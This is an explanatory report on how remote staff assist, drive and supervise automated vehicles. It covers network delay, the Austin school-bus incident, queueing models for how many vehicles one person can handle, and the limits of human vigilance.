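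Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that developers should choose between the two by looking at where the automation gets stuck, but tend to choose whichever is easier to build. Their example is a Level 4 lorry that travels between depots, mainly on motorways. Remote driving suits roadworks, accident scenes and long stretches without lane markings, because a person can drive straight through. Assistance is enough at a toll station, where the vehicle is stationary and the operator usually just has to work out what a member of staff wants it to do. Assistance also suits rerouting around bad weather, and it works much better than remote driving with patchy network coverage. When another road user does something sudden, neither kind of help can arrive in time, so the automation has to respond without help.

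This argument is based on the properties of each system, not on a trial, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. Much of the case for remote driving also rests on the premise that a vehicle must be stationary to receive assistance. If developers made assistance work in slow-moving vehicles, as the soft stop would, remote driving would lose some of its advantage. The method is still useful for a shuttle operator, who can list the places where the shuttle gets stuck and work out what kind of help would free it at each one.

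Remote driving has a more serious difficulty when the connection fails. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a remote driver who loses the connection halfway through a construction site that the automation cannot handle. The driver can no longer control the vehicle, and nobody can rely on the automation to find a safe place to stop, because it is outside its operating domain. Braking in a straight line may not be safe either. In earlier simulations of an urban road, several of the same researchers found that such braking could lead to a collision with a vehicle behind.

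One proposal would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using a system built for that purpose. Operators now select roads mainly by network performance, which no one can guarantee. The proposal would replace that test with one the manufacturer can design for and demonstrate. The same test would apply to remote assistance if the assistant guides a vehicle beyond its operating domain.

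On a fixed shuttle route, approval should cover most requests, such as whether a pile of leaves is harmless or whether the shuttle may pass a parked van. Suggested paths help where the road is wide enough and the shuttle can leave its mapped line. Remote driving is the hardest to justify as a routine service, but driving the shuttle a few metres at walking pace could clear a crossing or a tram track much sooner than sending a field team.

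Two robotaxi companies have tools for this kind of recovery. Tesla lets its remote staff take control only after the other options have failed. They must start with the car stationary, and the car limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, over a short distance and at fixed steering angles. Waymo says the specialist US staff who would use it have done so only in training. The company does not count this as remote driving. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, it would count only if the staff member's command bypasses the driving software.

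### What a delay costs

At 25 km/h a vehicle covers 6.9 metres every second, so if video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the control room, the vehicle is about 1.0 metre ahead of its position on the screen. At 500 milliseconds, the gap is 3.5 metres.

A remote driver faces this delay twice, once for the picture and once for the command, with their own reaction time in between. If each transmission takes 150 milliseconds and the driver needs one second to react, a vehicle moving at about 25 km/h travels 9 metres before it begins to brake. With 500 milliseconds each way, it travels almost 14 metres. Tesla's limit of 10 mph reduces these distances to roughly 6 and 9 metres.

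*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compiles the companies' latency figures. The table adds how far a vehicle would travel at 25 km/h during each one-way delay.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Distance at 25 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 0.7–1.0 m; worst case 3.5 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | None given | 1.0 m |
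| Waymo, Philippines centres | 250 ms | None given | 1.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None given | 1.4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | None given | 2.1 m and 0.6 m |
| Zoox | None given | 333 ms | 2.3 m |
| Aurora | None given | None given | – |
| Tesla | None given | None given | – |

The figures can't be used to rank the companies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports medians, so half of its transmissions take longer, while May Mobility gives a typical range. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla's silence about its delays is the most troubling because its staff may drive vehicles remotely.

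A stationary vehicle doesn't move while it waits for help, but the image the assistant sees may be out of date by the time it does. The assistant's thinking time adds far more to this delay than the network does. If five seconds pass between the image and the vehicle's response, a pedestrian at normal walking pace has covered 7 metres, or about two traffic lanes, and a car at 35 mph has travelled 78 metres. Moving the assistant from the Philippines to the United States would cut the round-trip network delay by about a fifth of a second.

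Markey's office treats Waymo's slower overseas connection as a safety risk. Based on the calculated delay, there is little support for that concern when the car is stopped, though it would be a strong objection to driving the car from overseas. Whether the answer can go out of date matters more. An assistant can safely identify a plastic bag, because it will still be a plastic bag ten seconds later. But if the assistant says the road is clear, that may be false before the message arrives, so the vehicle has to check again for itself. Zoox makes this argument, saying its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with what is really there.

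### How often people step in

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. May Mobility said the companies do not measure this in a standard way, so comparisons could be misleading. Waymo called the data a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is of little use for judging its software, since most requests need no human answer.

The objection to counting requests is fair, but Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude requests the software resolved alone, and Waymo withheld it too.

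Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6%. The company presents this as progress, and it suggests that the cars have become better at driving round things. But the share can fall even if the total number of interactions rises, so it does not show how much help a car needs in an hour. Anyone buying a shuttle service can ask for the hourly figure in the contract, with a definition of what counts as help.

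### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented wrong answer to a vehicle's request for help comes from Austin, Texas. This account follows the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

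An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it, passing between the bus and the Waymo. The Waymo sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove past in the lane to its right.

An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

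*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists five things that have to go right when a vehicle needs help with an unfamiliar situation. The software must detect the problem and make the vehicle safe, the call must get through, a skilled person must be free, that person must understand the scene, and they must have authority to act. In Austin, the car stopped, the call got through, and someone with authority replied. The error was in what the agent saw, knew or understood.

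The NTSB has not said which, nor has it described the images on the agent's screen or how long the agent looked at them. Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. This seems unlikely, because the bus's signals were on when the car stopped and still on when the car left. Passing cars may have briefly blocked the view. The agent may also have assumed the bus was not loading because other drivers weren't stopping for it.

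The wording of the question is another possible cause. It combines two points, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could deny either. Asking about them separately would have made the answer clearer. The car could also have kept checking the lights and stop arms itself, since they can change at any moment.

The NTSB opened its investigation in late January and had not determined a probable cause or published a final report by early December 2026. The investigation was likely to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, which would mean it ends in early 2027. The agency can only make recommendations and has no power to enforce them, although transport companies typically adopt them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

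### Whether a vehicle can refuse a wrong answer

Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Nuro says its system overrides any input that could create a safety risk, and Aurora's lorries act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Markey's office concluded that the Austin case "casts doubt on this assurance".

A vehicle can guard against some kinds of bad advice from a remote assistant better than others. If the assistant draws a path through a cyclist, the vehicle can detect the cyclist with its own sensors and wait. If the vehicle cannot tell whether a bus has active signals and asks the assistant, it has much less evidence with which to reject a false answer. The vehicle's check on advice is therefore weakest for the questions on which it needs a person's help.

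Waymo could reply that its cars also request help when their software is already fairly confident, so a request does not prove that the software had no answer of its own. In that case, the software in the Austin car may have had some evidence that the signals were active and still given more weight to the "No". A safer rule would require stronger evidence than one agent's "No" before the car moves, such as a second agent's opinion or retracted stop arms, because a mistaken "No" could lead to a child's death, whereas a "Yes" would only delay the car briefly.

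This is one of many such cases, and nobody has published how many of the others involved a remote agent. Waymo had finished a software update by 17 November 2025 to improve how its cars behave around school buses, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles for the same problem. By late January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen violations, including at least four since the update. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

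Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said at the time that none of the incidents had caused a collision and that the cars were better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Confirming either comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

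On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The company replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

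That reply is encouraging but incomplete. A violation can lead to a citation only if it is recorded. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, so an absence of citations is useful evidence there, but reports from Atlanta have depended on people who happened to be watching. The period also includes the summer holidays. If an agent's mistake caused some of the violations, better recognition of buses will prevent a repeat only if the car then stops asking for help or rejects the wrong answer. The regulator plans to determine what caused the incidents that followed the update.

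### Six roles instead of two

The companies argue that their remote staff are assistants and not drivers, and that safety therefore remains the vehicle's job. Koopman thinks this is the wrong distinction. In April 2026 Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, proposed six roles, each of which a person can perform on site or remotely:

- An operator continuously controls at least part of the vehicle's movement, such as the steering.
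- A supervisor watches the automation and must step in when necessary, whether or not the vehicle requests help.
- A decider answers a specific question or approves a specific plan when the vehicle asks.
- A responder deals with an open-ended problem, such as a crash, a stuck vehicle or a passenger in difficulty.
- A person on standby is ready to take up another role.
- A maintainer charges, cleans, inspects and repairs the vehicle, or diagnoses its faults.

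Koopman uses "supervisor" more narrowly than usual. "Remote supervisor" usually covers everyone in a control room who oversees vehicles, but Koopman's supervisor is someone who has to notice problems themselves. If the vehicle must notice the problem and ask for help, the person is a decider, who becomes a responder when the question becomes "what do I do now?"

The agent in Novi was a decider, but another Waymo agent there acted as a responder after a car hit a student in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes the same role in Beijing, where Yu Fei of the robotaxi company Pony.ai spent several hours during a hailstorm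 in September 2025 checking that cars had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside. No one drove a car remotely in either case, but a bad decision could have hurt somebody.

The division is most useful for assigning responsibility. Industry guidance from 2023 states that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions. Koopman strongly rejects this view in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, arguing that identifying an object or reading a traffic light is part of driving, whoever does it. A request for help only makes sense if the answer could change what the vehicle does, and a person whose answer changes that has affected safety.

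Waymo points out that an outside auditor found its programme consistent with the industry guidance. The audit is evidence of orderly training and procedures, but it cannot show that the guidance is right about safety. Rudin and colleagues are more cautious than the industry and want companies to develop and test remote assistance as a safety-critical function until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk.

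The roles also help a shuttle operator see which failures to prepare for. The people who watch Tampere's bus are supervisors in Koopman's sense, and their typical mistake would be to miss something. Stavanger's control centre also acts as a decider when the bus needs permission to change lane, and the danger then is that staff approve the change wrongly or too quickly. One person may do both jobs in the same minute, but a supervisor has to pay attention to the whole scene, while a decider needs a clear question and a good view of one part of it.

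Koopman does not want companies to shift all the blame to the person at the desk. He says responsibility should take account of human limits, and it is unjust to blame somebody whose job made a mistake inevitable. The agent in Novi may have been careless, or may have given a reasonable answer to a question that asked two things at once about a poor picture. Retraining would address carelessness, but the other problem would need a different prompt and a better view.

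## How many vehicles one person can supervise

While a remote supervisor helps one vehicle, the others have to operate without help. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively, therefore depends on how long a vehicle can operate without help and how long it takes to help it. Figures range from one vehicle to more than a hundred robots per person, mostly because the people were doing different jobs.

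### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time (NT) is how long a user can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user needs to get the robot working properly again.

A full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot occupies its user for IT of that. Its share of the user's attention is therefore IT / (NT + IT). The number of robots that would use up all of the user's attention is the inverse of that share:

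Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

A shuttle that runs for 19 minutes without help (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help takes up 5% of a person's time, so one person could supervise 20 of them (its fan-out). A remotely driven vehicle has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one.

A long neglect time isn't always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so its user can ignore it for longer. A shuttle company could likewise raise its fan-out by halving its shuttles' speed, but they would carry fewer passengers per hour. Anyone comparing two services should therefore look at requests for help per kilometre as well as per hour.

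Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing them until they stopped making progress. The results were consistently longer than the time users actually left the robots alone. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. A manufacturer that times its shuttles until the software can no longer proceed could overestimate neglect time for the same reason.

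### Why real capacity is lower

The formula assumes that each vehicle needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. In practice, two vehicles may need help at once, while at other times none does.

It also treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide that time into four parts: checking all the robots to choose one, getting reacquainted with that robot's situation, solving its problem, and entering the command. Checking takes longer as the fleet grows, and getting reacquainted takes longer when the robots are in very different places. In their experience, entering the command was a small part of the total, so a better touchscreen would save little time.

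Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, WT, to the formula:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs attention. In a simulation, one operator supervised four highly automated military drones. The predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67% when the calculation included these waits, most of which occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed attention. The number still fell by 36% when the drones needed the operator only for exceptions.

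Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic formula assumes they are busy all the time, so 70% is a better limit for planning.

### Sixty shuttles and one queue

Suppose a company runs 60 shuttles. On average, each requests help once every two hours, and an answer takes 90 seconds. The basic formula gives 120/1.5 + 1, or 81 shuttles per supervisor, so one person seems more than enough for 60.

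Queueing theory shows how long the shuttles would wait. The simplest model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other. It also assumes that the time per answer follows an exponential distribution, which means many short answers and a few long ones. The fleet sends 30 requests an hour and the supervisor can answer 40, so the supervisor is busy 75% of the time. The mean wait before the supervisor turns to a request is the busy share divided by the spare capacity:

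0.75 / (40 − 30) = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes

Three quarters of the requests have to wait, and about one in seven waits more than ten minutes. The supervisor is idle for a quarter of the day, but idle time during a quiet period can't be used later, when four shuttles request help at once.

If a second supervisor shares the queue, the mean wait falls to about 15 seconds, and only one request in five has to wait. The company could instead give each supervisor 30 shuttles, but the mean wait would then be 54 seconds, since one supervisor may be idle while the other has a queue. Supervisors with their own shuttles know them better, but to make up for the longer wait, that knowledge would have to cut the average time spent answering a request from 90 seconds to about 73.

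The table repeats the calculation for other fleet sizes.

| Shuttles | Share of time one supervisor is busy | Mean wait, one supervisor | Mean wait, two sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 56 | 70% | 3.5 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 4.5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 70 | 88% | 10.5 minutes | 21 seconds |
| 75 | 94% | 22.5 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 80 | 100% | Grows without limit | 30 seconds |

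The basic formula's answer of 81 is therefore roughly the fleet size at which the queue never clears. The 70% limit gives 56 shuttles. The formula with waiting time gives about 40, because at that fleet size the mean wait is 1.5 minutes and 120/(1.5 + 1.5) + 1 is 41. This formula counts a vehicle's waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time, which is too strict for a shuttle waiting safely at a stop but reasonable for a drone running down its battery.

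Small changes in the time per answer matter a lot when a supervisor is this busy. If the average rises from 90 seconds to two minutes, one supervisor with 60 shuttles can answer only 30 requests an hour, exactly as many as arrive, and the queue grows without limit. A company should measure answer times with the full fleet running, since they will probably be shorter in a trial with five shuttles.

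The model's figure of 4.5 minutes is slightly too high, because a shuttle that is already waiting sends no new requests. Allowing for this reduces the figure to about 3.3 minutes. Assuming that requests are independent is much more dangerous, because it can make an understaffed service look well staffed.

### When many vehicles call at once

If the same 30 requests an hour arrive in three groups of ten, the mean wait with one supervisor rises from 4.5 to 31.5 minutes. The supervisor is still busy 75% of the time, so a manager who looks only at workload would see no difference.

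Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, work out how to staff a remote support centre when tasks arrive in batches. In their system, a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its data ahead, software simulates several ways the situation could develop, and a pool of people responds to each simulation before the car gets there. One request therefore creates many tasks at once, and the centre needs enough people to handle these batches as well as the average load. They still find remote support substantially more efficient than a safety operator in every car. They note that disasters also produce batches of tasks.

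San Francisco had such an event on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it has made the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power cut, and these requests rose sharply. A backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller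 power cuts.

The account comes from the company, but there is little reason to doubt the failure the company admits. It omits the number of requests and the length of the delays, so the 7,000 crossings do not show how many cars needed a person.

The checks cause almost no delay when agents are free. When all the agents are busy, a car that could have crossed by itself waits in the road for one of them to confirm that it can. Traffic jams can then make the queue of requests harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may respond to a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for help.

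Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts in the area so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". Adding agents would have been a poor alternative. If all 60 shuttles in the earlier example sent a request at the same moment, one supervisor would need an hour and a half to answer them. Answering them all within five minutes would take about 20 people, who would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day. But the update reduces human checking on a day when junctions are unusually chaotic, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars cross them safely without confirmation, but its count of crossings does not separate those with an agent's answer from those without.

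The company also suspended the service once city officials had asked residents to stay off the streets. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A shuttle operator can prepare for this with little effort by choosing places to park off the road and deciding in advance how long the queue may get before service stops. Waymo told Senator Markey that it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected trips, but forecasts of ordinary demand will not help much in a power cut, because it changes how much help each trip needs.

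The same problem would be much larger if automation did all the driving in a country. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. The paper compares this workforce with 147,000 requests arriving together in an emergency, or almost eight per operator even if every operator were on duty. The 397-hour interval is based on how often Waymo's automation disengaged in California in 2018, so it is only a rough guide to how often cars request help today.

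### Watching several vehicles in a simulator

Supervisors who watch vehicles continuously face a different limit, because they have to notice problems themselves. Earlier estimates ranged from two to twelve vehicles per person. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) argues that they disagreed largely because researchers had not separated monitoring from intervening. Interventions differ in length and difficulty, so each experiment measured something different.

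Coventry University researchers tested monitoring alone in *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). They asked 24 experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring to watch between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry. The participants decided when a vehicle might need manual intervention and then passed it to a separate remote operator. The researchers measured how well participants monitored the vehicles, how well they understood what was happening, how heavy the workload felt and how good their decisions were.

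Participants understood the situation best with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. Those with only three tended to micromanage, often handing over vehicles they wrongly thought needed manual intervention. If each handover stops a shuttle, a supervisor with too few vehicles could make the service slower without making it safer.

The two accounts differ on how well people supervised nine vehicles. According to the paper's abstract, they could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, but according to the university's press release, performance "dropped considerably". The abstract is the better source, but it covers only temporary surges. A cautious operator would plan for five vehicles per person and accept nine for a few minutes, for example while a colleague deals with a breakdown.

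Handing some vehicles back after a surge may not immediately make the work feel easier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, a pair of studies with 34 participants, people monitoring simulated drone swarms still felt a higher workload after a small decrease in swarm size. Large changes seemed to reset how heavy the workload felt. Small increases or decreases hardly changed participants' measured performance.

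Participants in Coventry took 13 seconds on average to respond. A shuttle at 25 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time. A person watching five shuttles can notice one that is stuck or behaving oddly, but will usually respond too late to prevent a collision that develops within a few seconds.

In the experiment, someone else handled every vehicle that the participants handed over, so a control room with one person monitoring every five shuttles would also need remote operators. The participants were watching a simulation in which nobody could get hurt, so the results do not show how they would cope with a full shift in a real control room.

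### One person and a hundred robots

The highest figure comes from a military field exercise. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at an urban training site in Fort Campbell in November 2021. One "swarm commander" at a time directed small drones and ground robots that searched buildings for information, dealt with mock enemies and located a target. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and could not see the real robots.

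On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way. Shifts lasted from one hour to three and a half. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers counted 60 or more as overload.

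The estimates often crossed that threshold, but only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable ones were in the overload range, or about half an hour in 17 hours of data. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders still completed their missions, and they answer the question in their title with a firm yes.

The result is real, but it does not justify a shuttle operator giving one person a hundred vehicles. The commander mostly dealt with groups of robots. When told to survey a building, for example, the software chose suitable robots nearby and planned their routes. The team had prepared mission plans in simulation beforehand, and drones with low batteries flew back automatically. A commander with a hundred robots might therefore have had only a handful of tasks to follow. Passengers' problems can rarely be grouped this way. A supervisor can order a whole fleet to stop, but has to deal separately with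 a jammed door on one shuttle and a lost child on another.

Mock enemies in the exercise also disabled many robots before they got far into the site. The mission could succeed without them, but no passenger service could accept such losses. One person commanded the swarm, but many others kept it running by swapping batteries, looking after the hardware and acting as safety spotters in the field.

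The workload figures have weaknesses too. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours every week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, which is a serious weakness because the job is largely visual. The noise meter failed during the shifts, and some speech data is missing. The 3.2% is therefore a rough estimate for two experts, and a newly trained supervisor would probably be overloaded more often.

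Adams also sees a civilian use for such results in drone delivery. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, she argues that large-scale delivery makes business sense but will depend on one person being responsible for the aircraft.

### From one vehicle each to 43

Tallinn Airport has one remote supervisor for each shuttle. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent.

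The Waymo ratio includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If their average speed is 15 mph, roughly 1,600 are moving at a time, or 23 per agent. The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, who deal with collisions and the police and may spend far longer on one car.

Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or 106 seconds per ride. The average ride cannot use more agent time than that, and it probably uses much less, since agents need idle time to keep waits short.

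These figures are not enough to calculate the cars' neglect time, because no company would tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often its staff intervene. Waymo's ratio of 43 could reflect rare requests that take a long time to answer or frequent requests that take little time. The estimate of one request every 397 hours, with five minutes for each, would give a fan-out of 4,765, about a hundred times Waymo's actual ratio. Some of the difference must come from staffing for busy periods, and some probably comes from Waymo's low threshold for requesting help. Markey also asked for the companies' policies on staffing ratios, but May Mobility called the information confidential and Aurora gave no number.

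Tallinn and Waymo differ so widely because they give the job of noticing trouble to different parties. A supervisor who watches continuously has to look at each vehicle often enough to catch a problem early. If each look takes two seconds, checking five vehicles takes 10 seconds and checking 43 takes almost a minute and a half. The supervisor has to keep looking even if nothing goes wrong all day, so better automation does not reduce this work unless the company also changes the job.

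Waymo's agents answer requests instead of watching the cars, so a car that drives without trouble takes none of their time. Better automation therefore increases the number of cars per agent, but adding agents would not help a car that fails to detect its own mistake. A ratio of 43 cars per agent is evidence of how much Waymo relies on its software to request help, but it is weak evidence of how hard the agents work.

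One person can handle far fewer vehicles when driving them remotely, which takes full attention, than when answering requests. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses in a lorry operation rose steeply when there were more than about 1.7 lorries per remote driver (fewer than 0.6 drivers per lorry). One driver can cover more than one lorry presumably because lorries spend part of the day loading, unloading or parked.

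If the Coventry results hold on a real airfield, Tallinn could give each supervisor about five shuttles and still have someone watching all of them. To assign many more, the airport would have to stop continuous watching and rely on the shuttles to request help when they have a problem. It would then need enough supervisors to handle the requests, including those that arrive together when snow or a power cut affects every shuttle.

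## Keeping supervisors able to intervene

A supervisor with few enough vehicles to manage can still fail when one of them needs help. Good automation leaves people with little to do for hours or days, which makes them worse at stepping in when they have to. Psychologists described this problem in factories and cockpits long before anyone supervised a driverless shuttle.

### Less practice, harder cases

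The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants. Designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. Operators therefore keep the hardest cases and lose the easy work that used to give them practice.

Physical skill fades without use, especially the fine judgment of how far and when to move a control. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators changed a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible, and the output moved smoothly to its new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent months only monitoring may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own control is causing the swings. People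 usually take over after something has gone wrong, so the job then needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Zurich's remote cockpit will face the same problem once its former safety operators leave.

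Supervisors can get very little practice at taking over. In 2019 Waymo's test cars handed over to a person 110 times in 1.45 million miles, or once every 13,182 miles, according to Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021). At that rate, a safety operator who covered 100 miles a shift would take over about once in 130 shifts. More than half of the handovers involved perception problems, such as the software failing to detect an object correctly.

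### Attention over a long watch

Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for no more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines it as becoming less likely to identify rare but relevant events as monitoring goes on. One plausible reason is that each look at an unchanging screen gives the person less reason to look again.

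The half-hour figure is a rough guide for a control room. Five shuttles in traffic give a supervisor more to look at than a steady dial, so attention may last longer. The figure is still a reason to be cautious about short experiments. Each trial in Coventry's simulator lasted 15 minutes (Bogg and Birrell, 2026, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*), so the finding that people monitor best with five to seven vehicles comes from sessions that ended before much decline would be expected.

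Checking that people are awake does not ensure that they are paying attention. Some trains require the driver to hold down a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals, but drivers can learn to respond so automatically that they pass the check even when their vigilance has dropped. Bainbridge similarly noted that operators asked to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

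### Catching up with the situation

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once after paying attention to something else must decide with much less information.

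Newcastle University researchers measured this delay with a real vehicle in *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024). A 40-tonne electric lorry drove itself between the logistics company Vantec and a Nissan factory in north-east England, with a safety operator on board. At some points the lorry needed a remote driver to decide whether it should go, and at others it could stop and hand over the driving. While the lorry drove itself, the remote driver watched the monitors in one condition and read from a hand-held tablet in the other. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the driver looked and how quickly they responded.

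| Measure | Watching | Reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to first movement or word | 2.9 s | 8.2 s | 5.3 s longer |
| Request to decision | 6.1 s | 10.3 s | 4.2 s longer |
| First movement or word to decision | 3.2 s | 2.1 s | 1.1 s shorter |

The last row is the difference between the other two. It shows that once the distracted driver had begun to respond, the decision came sooner than in the watching condition. The researchers conclude that distraction slowed decision-making, but the whole delay came before the first response, and some of it was the time needed to put down the tablet. The driver may have decided sooner by skipping part of the checking, so the quicker decision is not reassuring.

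The sample is a bigger problem. *D33.4 Evaluation Report* (Li, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) gives the same four times, to the thousandth of a second, and states that the data came from one remote driver. The 2024 paper presents the times as averages and calls the delay significant, but does not say how many drivers took part. The result shows that a delay of several seconds can happen, but not how long a typical supervisor would take.

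A vehicle moving at 25 km/h travels 37 metres during a 5.3-second delay. The lorry stopped before handing over the driving, so the delay mattered less than it would in a moving vehicle. In Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024), one of the researchers expects a single remote driver to oversee several lorries. The distraction would then often be another lorry that needs help, and banning tablets would not prevent that.

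### Taking the machine's word

Good performance leads supervisors to over-trust automation. A supervisor who checks the automation's suggestions a hundred times and finds them correct each time has little reason to check the next one carefully. In the Coventry experiment, participants followed the vehicles' messages closely, intervening 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and leaving it alone 94% of the time when it did not.

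These rates suggest that supervisors would often accept a wrong message, though they do not prove over-trust, because following a correct message is the right response. Accepting suggestions too readily is more dangerous when the system suggests a target for a weapon.

Bogg and Birrell used the same 24 participants to test how an alert affects the decision to intervene. On-screen text gave the reason for each stop, and a timer showed how long the stop had lasted. The video had a green border while the vehicle was moving. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill, to show that the stop was probably temporary. A red border meant that the vehicle might be unable to continue.

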